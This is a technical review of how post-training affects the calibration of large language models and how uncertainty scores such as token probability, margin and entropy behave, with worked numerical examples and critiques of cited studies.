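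The distribution can also sharpen when the reward favors the second answer. If the second answer's reward is higher by 1, its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.83. The distribution becomes less concentrated only when the second answer's reward is higher by less than about 0.41, and it stays the same when the rewards are equal.

When a question has two possible answers, raising the probability of one from 0.6 to 0.92 has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.17. On another two-answer question, the same reward gap would raise a probability of 0.9 to 0.985, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.52. A single temperature therefore can't exactly reverse the change on both questions.

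Sharpening the probabilities doesn't always worsen calibration. If the answer with the higher reward were correct 92% of the time, a confidence of 0.92 would be well calibrated. The effect depends on how well the reward tracks correctness, including on questions unlike those used in training. The formula describes an optimum that real training may not reach, so it explains why over-confidence is likely but not how large it will be.

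### Base and post-trained models compared

The best-known early evidence is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which documented the effect of RLHF on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the finding that post-training can harm calibration even when accuracy improves. Later comparisons use open models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, where confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen letter.

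*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes reliability diagrams for four base models and their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The post-trained versions were consistently over-confident. Average ECE across the subjects was 23.68% for Gemma-3-12B-Instruct and 16.4% for Qwen3-8B, both released in 2025. Nine other post-trained models, nearly all from 2024, ranged from 12.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 24.9% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

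These MMLU figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Each is an average of 57 ECEs, some based on only about a hundred questions, and random differences between accuracy and confidence raise an ECE. Fitting a temperature to labelled questions still left most of the averages between 8% and 10%. On the larger medical set MedMCQA, the same correction reduced the ECE of three models to between 2% and 4%.

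Larger models can also be poorly calibrated. Luo and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) on MedMCQA fell with size within the model families they plotted, but it was still 21.8% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 21.2% for GPT-4o. On MathQA, a set of maths questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had an ECE of 30.7%, compared with 22.2% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

To separate the effects of the training stages, the researchers used Tulu 3, a 2024 series based on Llama-3.1-8B. The Allen Institute for AI developed the series and published the model after each stage. The table gives the ECE on MedMCQA for these models and for several versions of the older Llama-3-8B.

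| Starting model | Training | ECE on MedMCQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None (base model) | 9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Instruction tuning (Self-Instruct) | 17.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Repeated rounds of DPO | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR | 25.2 |

DPO raised Tulu 3's ECE by 10 percentage points, while results varied by only about one point between random splits of the data. The Brier score also worsened, from 0.237 to 0.282. Nakkiran and colleagues saw the same jump after DPO in the Mistral family, so results from two independent model series suggest that preference training is the stage that harms calibration most.

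The effect of supervised fine-tuning is less clear. It did little harm to calibration in the Mistral family, but the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B had nearly twice the ECE of its base model. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested task-specific fine-tuning across 216 combinations of six models, three tasks (translation, question answering and maths) and 12 confidence scores. It used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well a score ranks outputs by quality. Fine-tuning lowered this ratio in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and raised it in 104 (47 significant).

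This near-even split partly reflects the starting point, because an untuned model may not attempt the task at all. Between the end of the first pass over the training data and the end of the last, the ratio still fell in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of those falls were significant. In the individual outputs the study examined, scores based on token probabilities tended to become too high relative to quality, while scores based on agreement between samples tended to become too low. In one example, a model gave a correct answer about lightning a score of 0.39 before fine-tuning and a wrong answer a score of 0.70 afterwards.

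In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight classification tasks. Answer probabilities were often close to 1 in the instruction-tuned models, especially the larger ones, and varied more in the base models. The two groups received different prompts, so training may not explain the whole difference.

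In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast between Qwen2.5-14B and its instruct version on MMLU. They also compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer, converting the internal state at each layer into probabilities for the answer letters. Where both versions chose the same answer, these probabilities differed little through most of the network, but the instruct version ended with higher confidence, a pattern they call "confidence drift". Where the versions chose different answers, their probabilities diverged sharply at an intermediate layer.

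Confidence drift closely resembles the tilting example, in which the answer stays the same and only its probability rises. On questions where the base and instruct versions give the same answer, their accuracy is identical by definition. But some increase in confidence may be justified on these questions, because agreement is a sign that the answer is correct. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70 right, and the instruct version agrees with 65 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Accuracy on the 80 shared answers is 81%, so a confidence of 0.81 would be calibrated on them, and a confidence near 1 would be too high.

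### Proposed causes of the excess confidence

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the over-confidence to preference collapse. This happens when a model favours the preferred response in a pair more strongly than people do:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)+\pi(y_l \mid x)} > \Pr(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and the right-hand side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. The tilting formula shows how such a collapse can arise. In the usual model of human choices, a reward gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the better response. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, training with $\beta = 1$ gives the better response a probability of 73%, matching the share of people who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.5$, that probability rises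 to 88%, or to 92% if the reference model starts from the earlier probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

Xiao and colleagues argue that a model trained to favour one response over another also comes to strongly favour one letter in multiple-choice questions, whether or not it is correct. They tested four open models from 2023 and 2024, three of them trained with DPO, on 2,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. The ECEs ranged from 14.2% to 20.1%, but they chose these models for their poor calibration, and they note that Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. The results show over-confidence after preference training but don't show that it comes from learning to favour one response in a pair.

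An experiment by Luo and colleagues (2025) gives the idea some indirect support. It used CAPE, an earlier method that presents the options in several orders to reduce biases in the answer probabilities. On MMLU, CAPE lowered the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 13.9%. This suggests that part of the model's confidence depended on the order of the options, though combining several prompts would also smooth out other errors.

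Reward models may also contribute. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested them by adding confidence scores to the text of responses in RewardBench, a set of paired responses with a known better one. The reward models consistently rated the same response higher with a high confidence score than with a low one, even if it was the worse response in its pair. When the worse response had the high confidence score and the better response had the low one, the reward models picked the worse response much more often.

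RLHF with such a reward model will make confident statements more common. If the high-confidence version earns 1 more in reward than the low-confidence version and $\beta$ is 0.5, its odds against the low-confidence version rise by a factor of 7.4. The experiment is good evidence about stated confidence, but it did not test the token probabilities of the answers themselves. The two are plausibly connected, because a model that seldom hedges spreads its probability over fewer wordings.

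Another proposed cause is fine-tuning on facts the model already knows. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by another group, which found that the interaction between fine-tuning data and a model's prior knowledge can produce over-confidence. Cross-entropy loss may explain why. If a model already answers 95% of the fine-tuning questions correctly, the loss on them is lowest when its confidence is also about 95%. Training can reach that level by widening the gaps between logits on all questions, which can make the model over-confident on a harder test where it is right only 60% of the time.

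By the same reasoning, fine-tuning on questions that the model often gets wrong should lower its confidence, and the results of Xiao and colleagues fit this. Their four models answered between 43% and 63% of the test questions correctly, so when the models were trained with cross-entropy on 3,000 similar questions, many of the labels must have contradicted their first choices. After this training, the ECEs fell to between 2.4% and 6.5%.

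The chat format may also contribute to over-confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite their earlier experiments, in which instruction-tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied it.

### What training on checkable answers does

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of RLVR. They trained Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each maths problem, GRPO samples a group of responses and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.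 A problem has no effect on training only when all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong.

The reward for correct responses pushes the model towards a single final answer, but it doesn't require a single wording or line of reasoning. The expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses, so ten correct solutions with a probability of 0.1 each give the same expected reward as one solution with a probability of 1. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far when they state, as a proposition, that without a term rewarding variety, any optimal model puts all of its probability on one response.

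During training, the average confidence on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The model had already gone through post-training when the experiment began, so this increase was in addition to any effect of the earlier stages.

Whether calibration became worse depends on the measure. Averaged over five sets of maths problems, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the ECE of the token-based confidence fell from 0.311 to 0.248. ECE fell on all five sets and on two of three programming benchmarks. Ma and colleagues also report a "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose on all eight benchmarks, and its average in maths rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

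ECE fell even as confidence rose, because confidence was already high and accuracy had more room to grow. On the AIME problems, accuracy rose by 15 points, from 27.5% to 42.5%, while average confidence rose by about 10 points. The gap between them therefore shrank from about 60 points to 56, although the model became more certain of its wrong answers.

Some of the published numbers don't match their definitions. Positive calibration error omits some of the ECE's terms, none of which can be negative, so it should never exceed the ECE. The averages of 0.362 and 0.248 break this rule, perhaps because the calculation divided by the number of answers in the over-confident bins alone. The confidence scores are also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of the token probabilities over the whole response, but for a 500-token solution, a product of 0.88 would require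 an average of more than 0.9997 per token. They may have normalised for length or scored only the final answer. The rise in confidence is therefore more credible than the exact amount of over-confidence.

Other results do not show that calibration generally worsens. The RLVR stage of Tulu 3 changed the ECE on MedMCQA by only 0.1 points, but that stage trained mainly on maths and on instructions that a program can check, so it may have had little influence on medical questions. The mixed chain-of-thought results of Nakkiran and colleagues are inconclusive because the study did not separate models trained with RLVR from other post-trained models.

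## How a correct answer ends up with a small share or a narrow lead

Post-training pushes probabilities up on average, but many correct answers still get a small share of the probability or barely lead a rival. This can happen because the answer has several wordings, because the question has several correct answers, because the question is ambiguous, or because the model doesn't know the answer. The softmax can produce the same numbers in all four cases, but only ignorance is a reason to distrust the answer. An ambiguous question is a reason to ask what the user meant. (Over-correcting an over-confident model can also make its probabilities too low, but that happens after the softmax.)

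### One answer in several wordings

Suppose a user asks for the most populous country in North America. A model gives "United States" a probability of 0.30, "USA" 0.20, "the United States" 0.12 and "the US" 0.08. "Canada" gets 0.28, and one other wrong answer gets the remaining 0.02. "United States" leads "Canada" by only 0.02, but the probabilities of the four correct strings add up to 0.70, so the correct meaning leads by 0.42. Software that flags answers with a confidence below 0.5 would flag "United States" if it used that string's probability of 0.30, but not if it used the combined 0.70.

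Entropy changes in the same way. For probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which gives 1.57 nats over the six strings and 0.68 nats over the three meanings. The gap of 0.89 nats has an exact interpretation. If meaning $k$ has probability $\pi_k$, and $H_k$ is the entropy of the wordings within it, then

$$H_{\text{strings}} = H_{\text{meanings}} + \sum_k \pi_k H_k$$

The four correct wordings have a combined probability of 0.70, split 43%, 29%, 17% and 11%. The entropy of this split is 1.27 nats. The choice of wording therefore contributes 0.70 × 1.27 = 0.89 nats to the entropy over strings, which is more than half of the total.

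Splitting probability between wordings can also change which answer ranks first. If 0.03 of the probability moved from "United States" to "USA", "Canada" would become the most likely string, at 0.28 against 0.27 for "United States", even though the correct meaning would still have a total probability of 0.70.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a real model of how much a score can depend on a single word. The model reads a short passage about Addison, who practises for months before taking a driving test, and has to choose between "excited", "careless" and "devoted". The correct option, "devoted", scored 0.04, while the related words "dedicated", "dedication" and "commitment" scored 0.94, 0.39 and 0.11. These four scores add up to 1.48, so they can't be shares of one distribution over complete answers. Perhaps each was normalised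 separately against the other options.

Jiang and colleagues then added up the probabilities of paraphrases, made by translating each option into German and back. For a 3-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model from 2020, this lowered the ECE from 0.057 to 0.051 on one group of multiple-choice tests and from 0.144 to 0.122 on a harder one. It made no difference on questions whose answers were spans of a given passage. Fitting a temperature lowered the multiple-choice ECEs further, to 0.049 and 0.075. Wording therefore seems to have caused only a small part of the miscalibration, although the prompts listed the options, which should already have made the model favour those wordings.

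### Surface form competition and the correction for prior likelihood

Different strings for the same concept compete for a fixed amount of probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and studied how it affects multiple-choice tests that score the text of each option without showing the model the list. One question is about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't on the list. The probability given to "bathtub" doesn't count towards the correct option, so a wrong option, "puddle", can score higher.

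Their correction divides the probability of each option by its prior likelihood, meaning its probability after a short text that contains no question:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with the question, and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a neutral stub such as "? the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is called domain conditional pointwise mutual information. Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.0005 after the stub, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.0002 and 0.000002. After the question, "puddle" is five times as probable as "whirlpool bath", but its ratio is 2, compared with 100 for "whirlpool bath".

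By Bayes' rule, the ratio of an answer's probability given the question to its probability without the question is proportional to the probability of the question given the answer. Several wordings can all make the same question likely, so they no longer compete for probability. For the sentence "The bar closed because it was 3 AM", GPT-3 gave the ending a log-probability of about −16. Changing the time to 3:30 lowered this to about −20, making the ending roughly 55 times less probable. When Holtzman and colleagues reversed the order, so that the model scored "the bar closed" after each time, both versions had a log-probability of about −12.

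Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes with up to 16 test sets. Depending on model size, it was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the sets. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA (elementary science) and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier half of ARC, which also consists of science questions. They suggest that many correct answers in that set are stock phrases, so a high prior likelihood is itself a sign that an answer is correct.

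Holtzman and colleagues conclude that raw probabilities do worse than the correction mainly because different wordings compete. Their evidence is a reversed version of COPA, a test of cause and effect, in which every option leads to the same final string, so wordings can't compete. If the conclusion is right, raw probabilities should do clearly better on this version than on the original. Averaged over the eight model sizes, accuracy rose only from 71.9% to 72.7%, and it improved for just four of them. The correction reached 74.8% on the original questions. The small gain is weak support for the conclusion, although the reversed sentences are less natural, which may hide part of the improvement.

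The correction can be used to choose an answer, but its ratio can't be read as a confidence because it can be far above 1. Researchers still use versions of it. For example, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) subtracts each option's log-probability in a neutral context to offset a preference for shorter labels.

Dividing by a prior can also correct a model's general preference for one label, as Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) found in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B 1,000 logic questions with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown" in equal numbers. "Unknown" scored highest on 999 of them, so accuracy was 33.3%, no better than guessing. For one question whose correct answer was "true", the log-scores correspond to shares of 8% for "true", 6% for "false" and 86% for "unknown".

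Yan and colleagues added a fixed offset to the log-score of each label, which multiplies its probability by a constant. In the example, this raised the share of "true" to 64%. Accuracy over the whole test rose to 60.2%, as 371 wrong answers became right and 102 right answers became wrong. The offsets were the same for every question, so the scores must already have contained information about which answers were correct. Yan and colleagues fitted the offsets without using the correct answers, but they needed to know how common each label should be.

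### When competition can change the answer

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, objected that earlier work had inferred competition from gains in accuracy without measuring it. A direct measurement would need a list of every synonym of every option, so they derived an upper bound. Let $M$ be the total probability of the listed options, $p_1$ the probability of the leading option and $p_2$ that of the runner-up. Competition cannot change the answer if

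$$1 - M < p_1 - p_2$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of that 0.10 went to synonyms of "puddle", adding it would raise "puddle" only to 0.45, still below 0.55. In the North America example, a test that lists only "USA" at 0.20 and "Canada" at 0.28 leaves 0.52 outside the list. That is much more than Canada's lead of 0.08, so competition could change the answer, and in this case it does.

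The team tested six models, all now obsolete, on three multiple-choice tests. Listing the lettered options in the prompt and adding one worked example raised $M$ to nearly 100% for every model. With two examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers.

Across prompts, accuracy on MMLU tended to rise with $M$ for some models and fall for others. The rank correlation between the two was 1.00 for the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, but −0.84 for two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT-30B. These base models did best when the prompt contained only the question, perhaps because such a prompt most resembles their training text.

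Listing the options without the question raised $M$ on MMLU from 0 to 67% on average. Adding the question then raised $M$ by only 3 points but accuracy by 12. The list mainly indicates which strings are allowed, while the question helps the model choose between them. A high total for the listed options is therefore not evidence that the model can pick the right one.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that dividing by an answer's prior likelihood always improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but generally reduced it for the two strongest models when it did. This is possibly because an answer that fits many questions has a high prior, so dividing by that prior can make its score too low even when it is correct. They recommend dividing by the prior for base models given only the question, and using lettered options without this correction for instruction-tuned models.

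Competition between wordings is therefore unlikely to explain a low probability when a current chat model chooses between letters. It still matters for open questions and for tests that score the text of the options. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that such tests can give different scores to two phrasings of the same answer.

### Several correct answers

Adding up the probabilities of different wordings doesn't help when the correct answers have different meanings. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, asked LLaMA-2 for the name of one US president. The most likely first name, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377, because "Abraham" and many others were also correct. When they asked about the future of the universe, the model gave its top token a very high probability, so it appeared more certain about an unsolved question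 than about an easy one. They attribute the high probability to the model having learned only one hypothesis.

One explanation is that softmax keeps only the differences between logits. A model that saw a question three times in training, with three different answers, may therefore produce the same probabilities as one that saw it 3,000 times with the same three answers. One uncertainty score uses the raw logits to try to tell these cases apart.

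The probabilities alone cannot show whether a model is split between correct answers or unsure which answer is correct. Suppose a model gives "Abraham Lincoln" and "Andrew Johnson" 0.5 each. Both answers are right if the user asked for any US president, but only Lincoln is right if the user asked for the 16th. The margin is zero and the entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, so any score computed only from these two probabilities is also the same.

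Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this matters. They used GPT-5 and human checkers to build 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, another asks for any one of several correct answers, and the third lacks a detail needed to answer it. They tested GPT-4.1 and four open instruction-tuned models from 2024 and 2025 with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows average prediction-rejection ratios for four of the 16 uncertainty scores they tested. A ratio of 1 means a perfect ranking of answers, and 0 means a random one.

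| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores did worse on questions with several correct answers. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, declined as much as sequence probability, as expected if the correct answers differ in meaning. But stated confidence declined the most, even though correct answers do not compete for probability as directly in that score. Competition may therefore not be the whole explanation. The rewritten questions may also differ in difficulty, or in how easily a model can recognise its own errors on them.

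### Ambiguous questions

An ambiguous question can also divide the probability between answers. Suppose a question has two readings, and users mean the first one 60% of the time. A model that can answer both correctly could give the two answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and its confidence of 0.60 would be calibrated. If it gave the first answer 0.95 instead, it would be over-confident by 0.35, and its probabilities would not indicate that the question had a second reading.

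This second outcome seems to be common. Goloburda and colleagues report that uncertainty scores are too high when a question has several correct answers and too low when it is ambiguous. For ambiguous questions, they count a response as correct only if it asks for clarification, so a response that gives the right answer for one reading is marked wrong.

*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, using the length-normalised probability of each answer as its confidence. The smoothed calibration error was 0.543, and 43% of the answers exactly matched a reference. If only exact matches count as correct, under-confidence alone could produce an error of at most 0.43, so some of the error must come from over-confidence. This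 agrees with the paper's multiple-choice results, where over-confidence was the main problem.

The team also looked for directions in the model's internal activations that separate ambiguous sentences from clear rewrites. Fine-tuning the model to favour changes along these directions lowered the error to 0.090. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.127, and fine-tuning that favoured random directions lowered it to 0.136, so most of the improvement did not depend on favouring the ambiguity directions. Nikas and colleagues acknowledge that these directions may not represent ambiguity itself, and that they did not compare them with directions for uncertainty or difficulty.

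*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) provides better evidence that ambiguity interferes with uncertainty scores. In its experiments, six uncertainty scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on questions with several plausible answers. Adding a label for whether each question was ambiguous improved the predictions, even when another model had predicted the label. For some scores, the prediction-rejection ratio rose by more than 10 points on standard datasets. The labels helped even on datasets that are supposed to contain no ambiguous questions.

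### Renormalising over the listed options

Researchers who test models on multiple-choice questions often ignore every token except the option letters. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) takes the 20 most likely next tokens, keeps the letters among them and divides by their total. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of option letters, the new probability is

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} p(y' \mid x)}$$

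Nikas and colleagues renormalise the probabilities of the letters A to D, dividing each by their total. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.24, B 0.04, C 0.01 and D 0.01. The remaining 0.70 goes to other tokens, such as "The" or a line break. Dividing by the total of 0.30 raises A from 0.24 to 0.80 and its lead over B from 0.20 to 0.67. If A is correct on half of such questions, the model is under-confident by 0.26 before renormalising and over-confident by 0.30 afterwards, although neither the model nor its answers have changed.

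Renormalising can change the order of the questions, although it preserves the order of the options within each one. Suppose that on a second question A has a probability of 0.57 and the four letters together have 0.95, so A's renormalised probability is 0.60. The second answer ranks as more reliable than the first on raw probability (0.57 against 0.24) but less reliable after renormalising (0.60 against 0.80). Renormalising can therefore affect AUROC as well as ECE.

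Whether renormalising is justified depends on why the other tokens received probability. If the 0.70 went to other ways of starting the reply, such as "The answer is A", it contains no information about whether A is correct, so removing it is reasonable. This seems to be the usual case. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) hypothesised that raw probabilities would capture a model's general uncertainty, but found that the total for the letters depended mainly on how well the model understood the task, and that renormalising clearly improved calibration. Its example is a base model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B (2025), and base models are the most likely to continue a prompt with something other than a letter.

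Renormalising removes a real reason for doubt if the missing probability belongs to an answer outside the list, because the listed options' probabilities then add up to 1 even when none of them is correct. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found a similar problem with probabilities that models state in words. Without a "none of the above" option, the models assigned unreasonable confidence to the answers they listed, and performance fell on every measure, especially for smaller models.

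Renormalising also can't recover probability that went to another wording of a listed option. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) illustrates this problem, called surface form competition, with a three-word vocabulary. Asked "Who barks?", a model gives "dog" 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4. If the options are only "dog" and "cat", renormalising raises "cat" from 0.4 to 0.57, so the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Adding the probability of "puppy" to that of "dog" first would give the correct answer 0.6.

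Renormalising changes the probabilities less when the letters' total probability is closer to 1. If the total is 0.98, a probability of 0.60 rises only to 0.61. Most instruction-tuned models are probably close to this total when the prompt lists lettered options, so any large over-confidence they show on such tests must have another source. Publishing the total alongside the renormalised confidence would let readers check how much renormalising changed it.

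## Uncertainty scores read from one token position

Developers often need a confidence score for a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option or the first word of a name. The simplest scores summarise the probabilities at that position, so any over-confidence or under-confidence in those probabilities also affects the scores. LogTokU, a score proposed in 2025, uses the raw logits instead, because they might contain information that softmax discards.

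### Maximum probability, margin and entropy

Let $p_{(1)}$ be the largest probability at a position and $p_{(2)}$ the second largest. The maximum-probability score is $p_{(1)}$, and the margin is $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$. Both scores rise as the model becomes more confident, while entropy falls. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and its maximum over $K$ tokens is $\ln K$, when they are all equally probable.

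The table shows how the three scores shift when changing the temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities for logits of 4, 2 and 1.

| Temperature | Probabilities | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

Sharpening makes an answer look more certain on all three scores, whether or not it is correct. Switching scores therefore doesn't remove over-confidence that comes from post-training.

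With only two candidates, the three scores always rank questions in the same order, because each depends only on $p_{(1)}$. With more candidates, they can disagree. For example, if the candidates for one question have probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the margin is 0.01 and the entropy is 0.74 nats. If the top candidate for another question has probability 0.50 and ten others have 0.05 each, the margin is 0.45 and the entropy is 1.84 nats. The first question is therefore more uncertain by margin but less uncertain by entropy.

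The maximum probability is 0.50 in both cases. If the model is calibrated, each top answer has a 50% chance of being correct, so the maximum probability is the right score for deciding whether to trust it. Margin and entropy are useful for other decisions. The margin of 0.01 in the first case means that a slight change of wording could produce a different answer. Entropy reflects how many alternatives remain. The two leading candidates cover 99% of the probability in the first case but only 55% in the second.

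Some programs use the difference between the two highest logits as the margin. At a temperature of 1, this equals $\ln(p_{(1)}/p_{(2)})$, which is 0.02 for the first question and 2.3 for the second. *UT-ACA* (2026), which presents a method for processing long documents, tested this logit margin as a detector of unreliable tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, using labels from another language model. The logit margin's mean accuracy was close to chance, while a detector trained on the model's internal states reached about 71%. The test included tokens at all positions in a text, where a small margin often means only that several words would fit.

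Entropy is sensitive to the many tokens with tiny probabilities. If the top token has 0.9 and a single rival has the other 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If 100,000 tokens share that 0.1 equally, it is 1.48 nats. Researchers therefore often compute entropy over the most likely tokens only. *The First Token Knows* (2026) renormalises the top 100 probabilities and defines a confidence score between 0 and 1:

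$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

The question with two close candidates would get 0.84, and the one with ten weak rivals 0.60.

The choice of cut-off may matter little in practice. *How Confident Is the First Token?* (Chen, Ju and Qi, 2026) compared the average entropy over the top 50 tokens with that over the whole vocabulary on six classification datasets. Using the whole vocabulary raised the average from 0.443 to 0.457 bits on one dataset and changed it by less than 0.001 bits on the other five.

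The score also depends on the token's position. A reply may open with a line break or "Answer:", so *The First Token Knows* skips these and reads the first token that carries content. That token may be only part of a word. Llama models, for instance, split "positive" into "pos" and "itive". If two labels begin with the same token, that token's probability is the sum of both labels' probabilities.

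### DeepSeek-v3.2 on MMLU-Pro

Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, measured maximum probability and entropy for DeepSeek-v3.2, an open model released in late 2025 with about 685 billion parameters. Sun tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions with ten options each, and normalised the probabilities of the ten answer letters to add up to 1.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
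|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 7,306 | 4,726 | 12,032 |
| Mean maximum probability | 0.554 | 0.249 | 0.434 |
| Mean entropy (nats) | 0.844 | 1.567 | 1.128 |

Both scores separate correct from wrong answers on average. Sun used thresholds on the two scores to flag 7,347 questions as uncertain. The model had answered 42.6% of these correctly, compared with 89.1% of the rest. About 510 wrong answers were left unflagged, and no threshold of this kind can flag them without also flagging many correct ones.

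Accuracy was 60.7% and mean confidence was 43.4%, so the model appears under-confident by 17 points. The published averages suggest that these confidence scores were not ordinary token probabilities, so the result may not be an exception to the over-confidence that Luo and colleagues found in post-trained models on multiple-choice tests.

The evidence comes from the Brier score, which Sun calculated over all ten options. For a correct answer with the maximum probability $p_{(1)}$, it is

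$$1 - 2p_{(1)} + \sum_i p_i^2$$

The sum of squares can't exceed $p_{(1)}$, and equals it only if every option with a nonzero probability has the same probability. In that case, the Brier score for a correct answer is $1 - p_{(1)}$. For the correct answers, Sun reports a mean Brier score of 0.446196 and a mean maximum probability of 0.553804, which add up to exactly 1. The mean entropy also matches the mean of $-\ln p$ for the correct option to six decimal places, which also requires ties. So on practically every correctly answered question, either one option must have had probability 1, or several must have been tied at 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

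Sun's later results fit this explanation. Across 16 combinations of thresholds, the share of flagged questions was always 52.8%, 61.1% or 76.3%. With ordinary probabilities the share would have changed gradually, but with ties it changes only when a threshold passes a value such as 1/2 or 1/3.

DeepSeek-v3.2's first-attempt accuracies are also oddly low. It answered only 14% of the history questions and 16% of the law questions correctly, when guessing would give 10%. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much smaller model from 2024, is listed at 57% on history when it reasons in writing. After a second prompt to start afresh, DeepSeek-v3.2's history accuracy rose to 75%. Sun attributes such gains to knowledge that the model failed to use on its first attempt. Alternatively, the program may have parsed many of the first replies incorrectly, since the prompt called for working as well as a letter.

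The same method gave a mean maximum probability of 0.43 for Qwen3-30B, which was 76% accurate, and 0.38 for Qwen3-235B, which was 81% accurate. These gaps are even larger, and they probably reflect the method more than the models. The measurements show that the experiment's score was related to correctness, but they are not good evidence that DeepSeek-v3.2 is under-confident.

### Label priors

A model may favour a label regardless of the input, for example because the word is common in its training text, and this preference distorts all three scores. In the logic test by Yan and colleagues, the model nearly always chose "unknown". For one question, it gave 86% to "unknown", 8% to "true" and 6% to "false". The margin of 0.78 and the entropy of 0.50 nats, well below the maximum of 1.10, make the answer look fairly certain. The answer was wrong, and most of the apparent certainty came from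 the model's general preference for "unknown".

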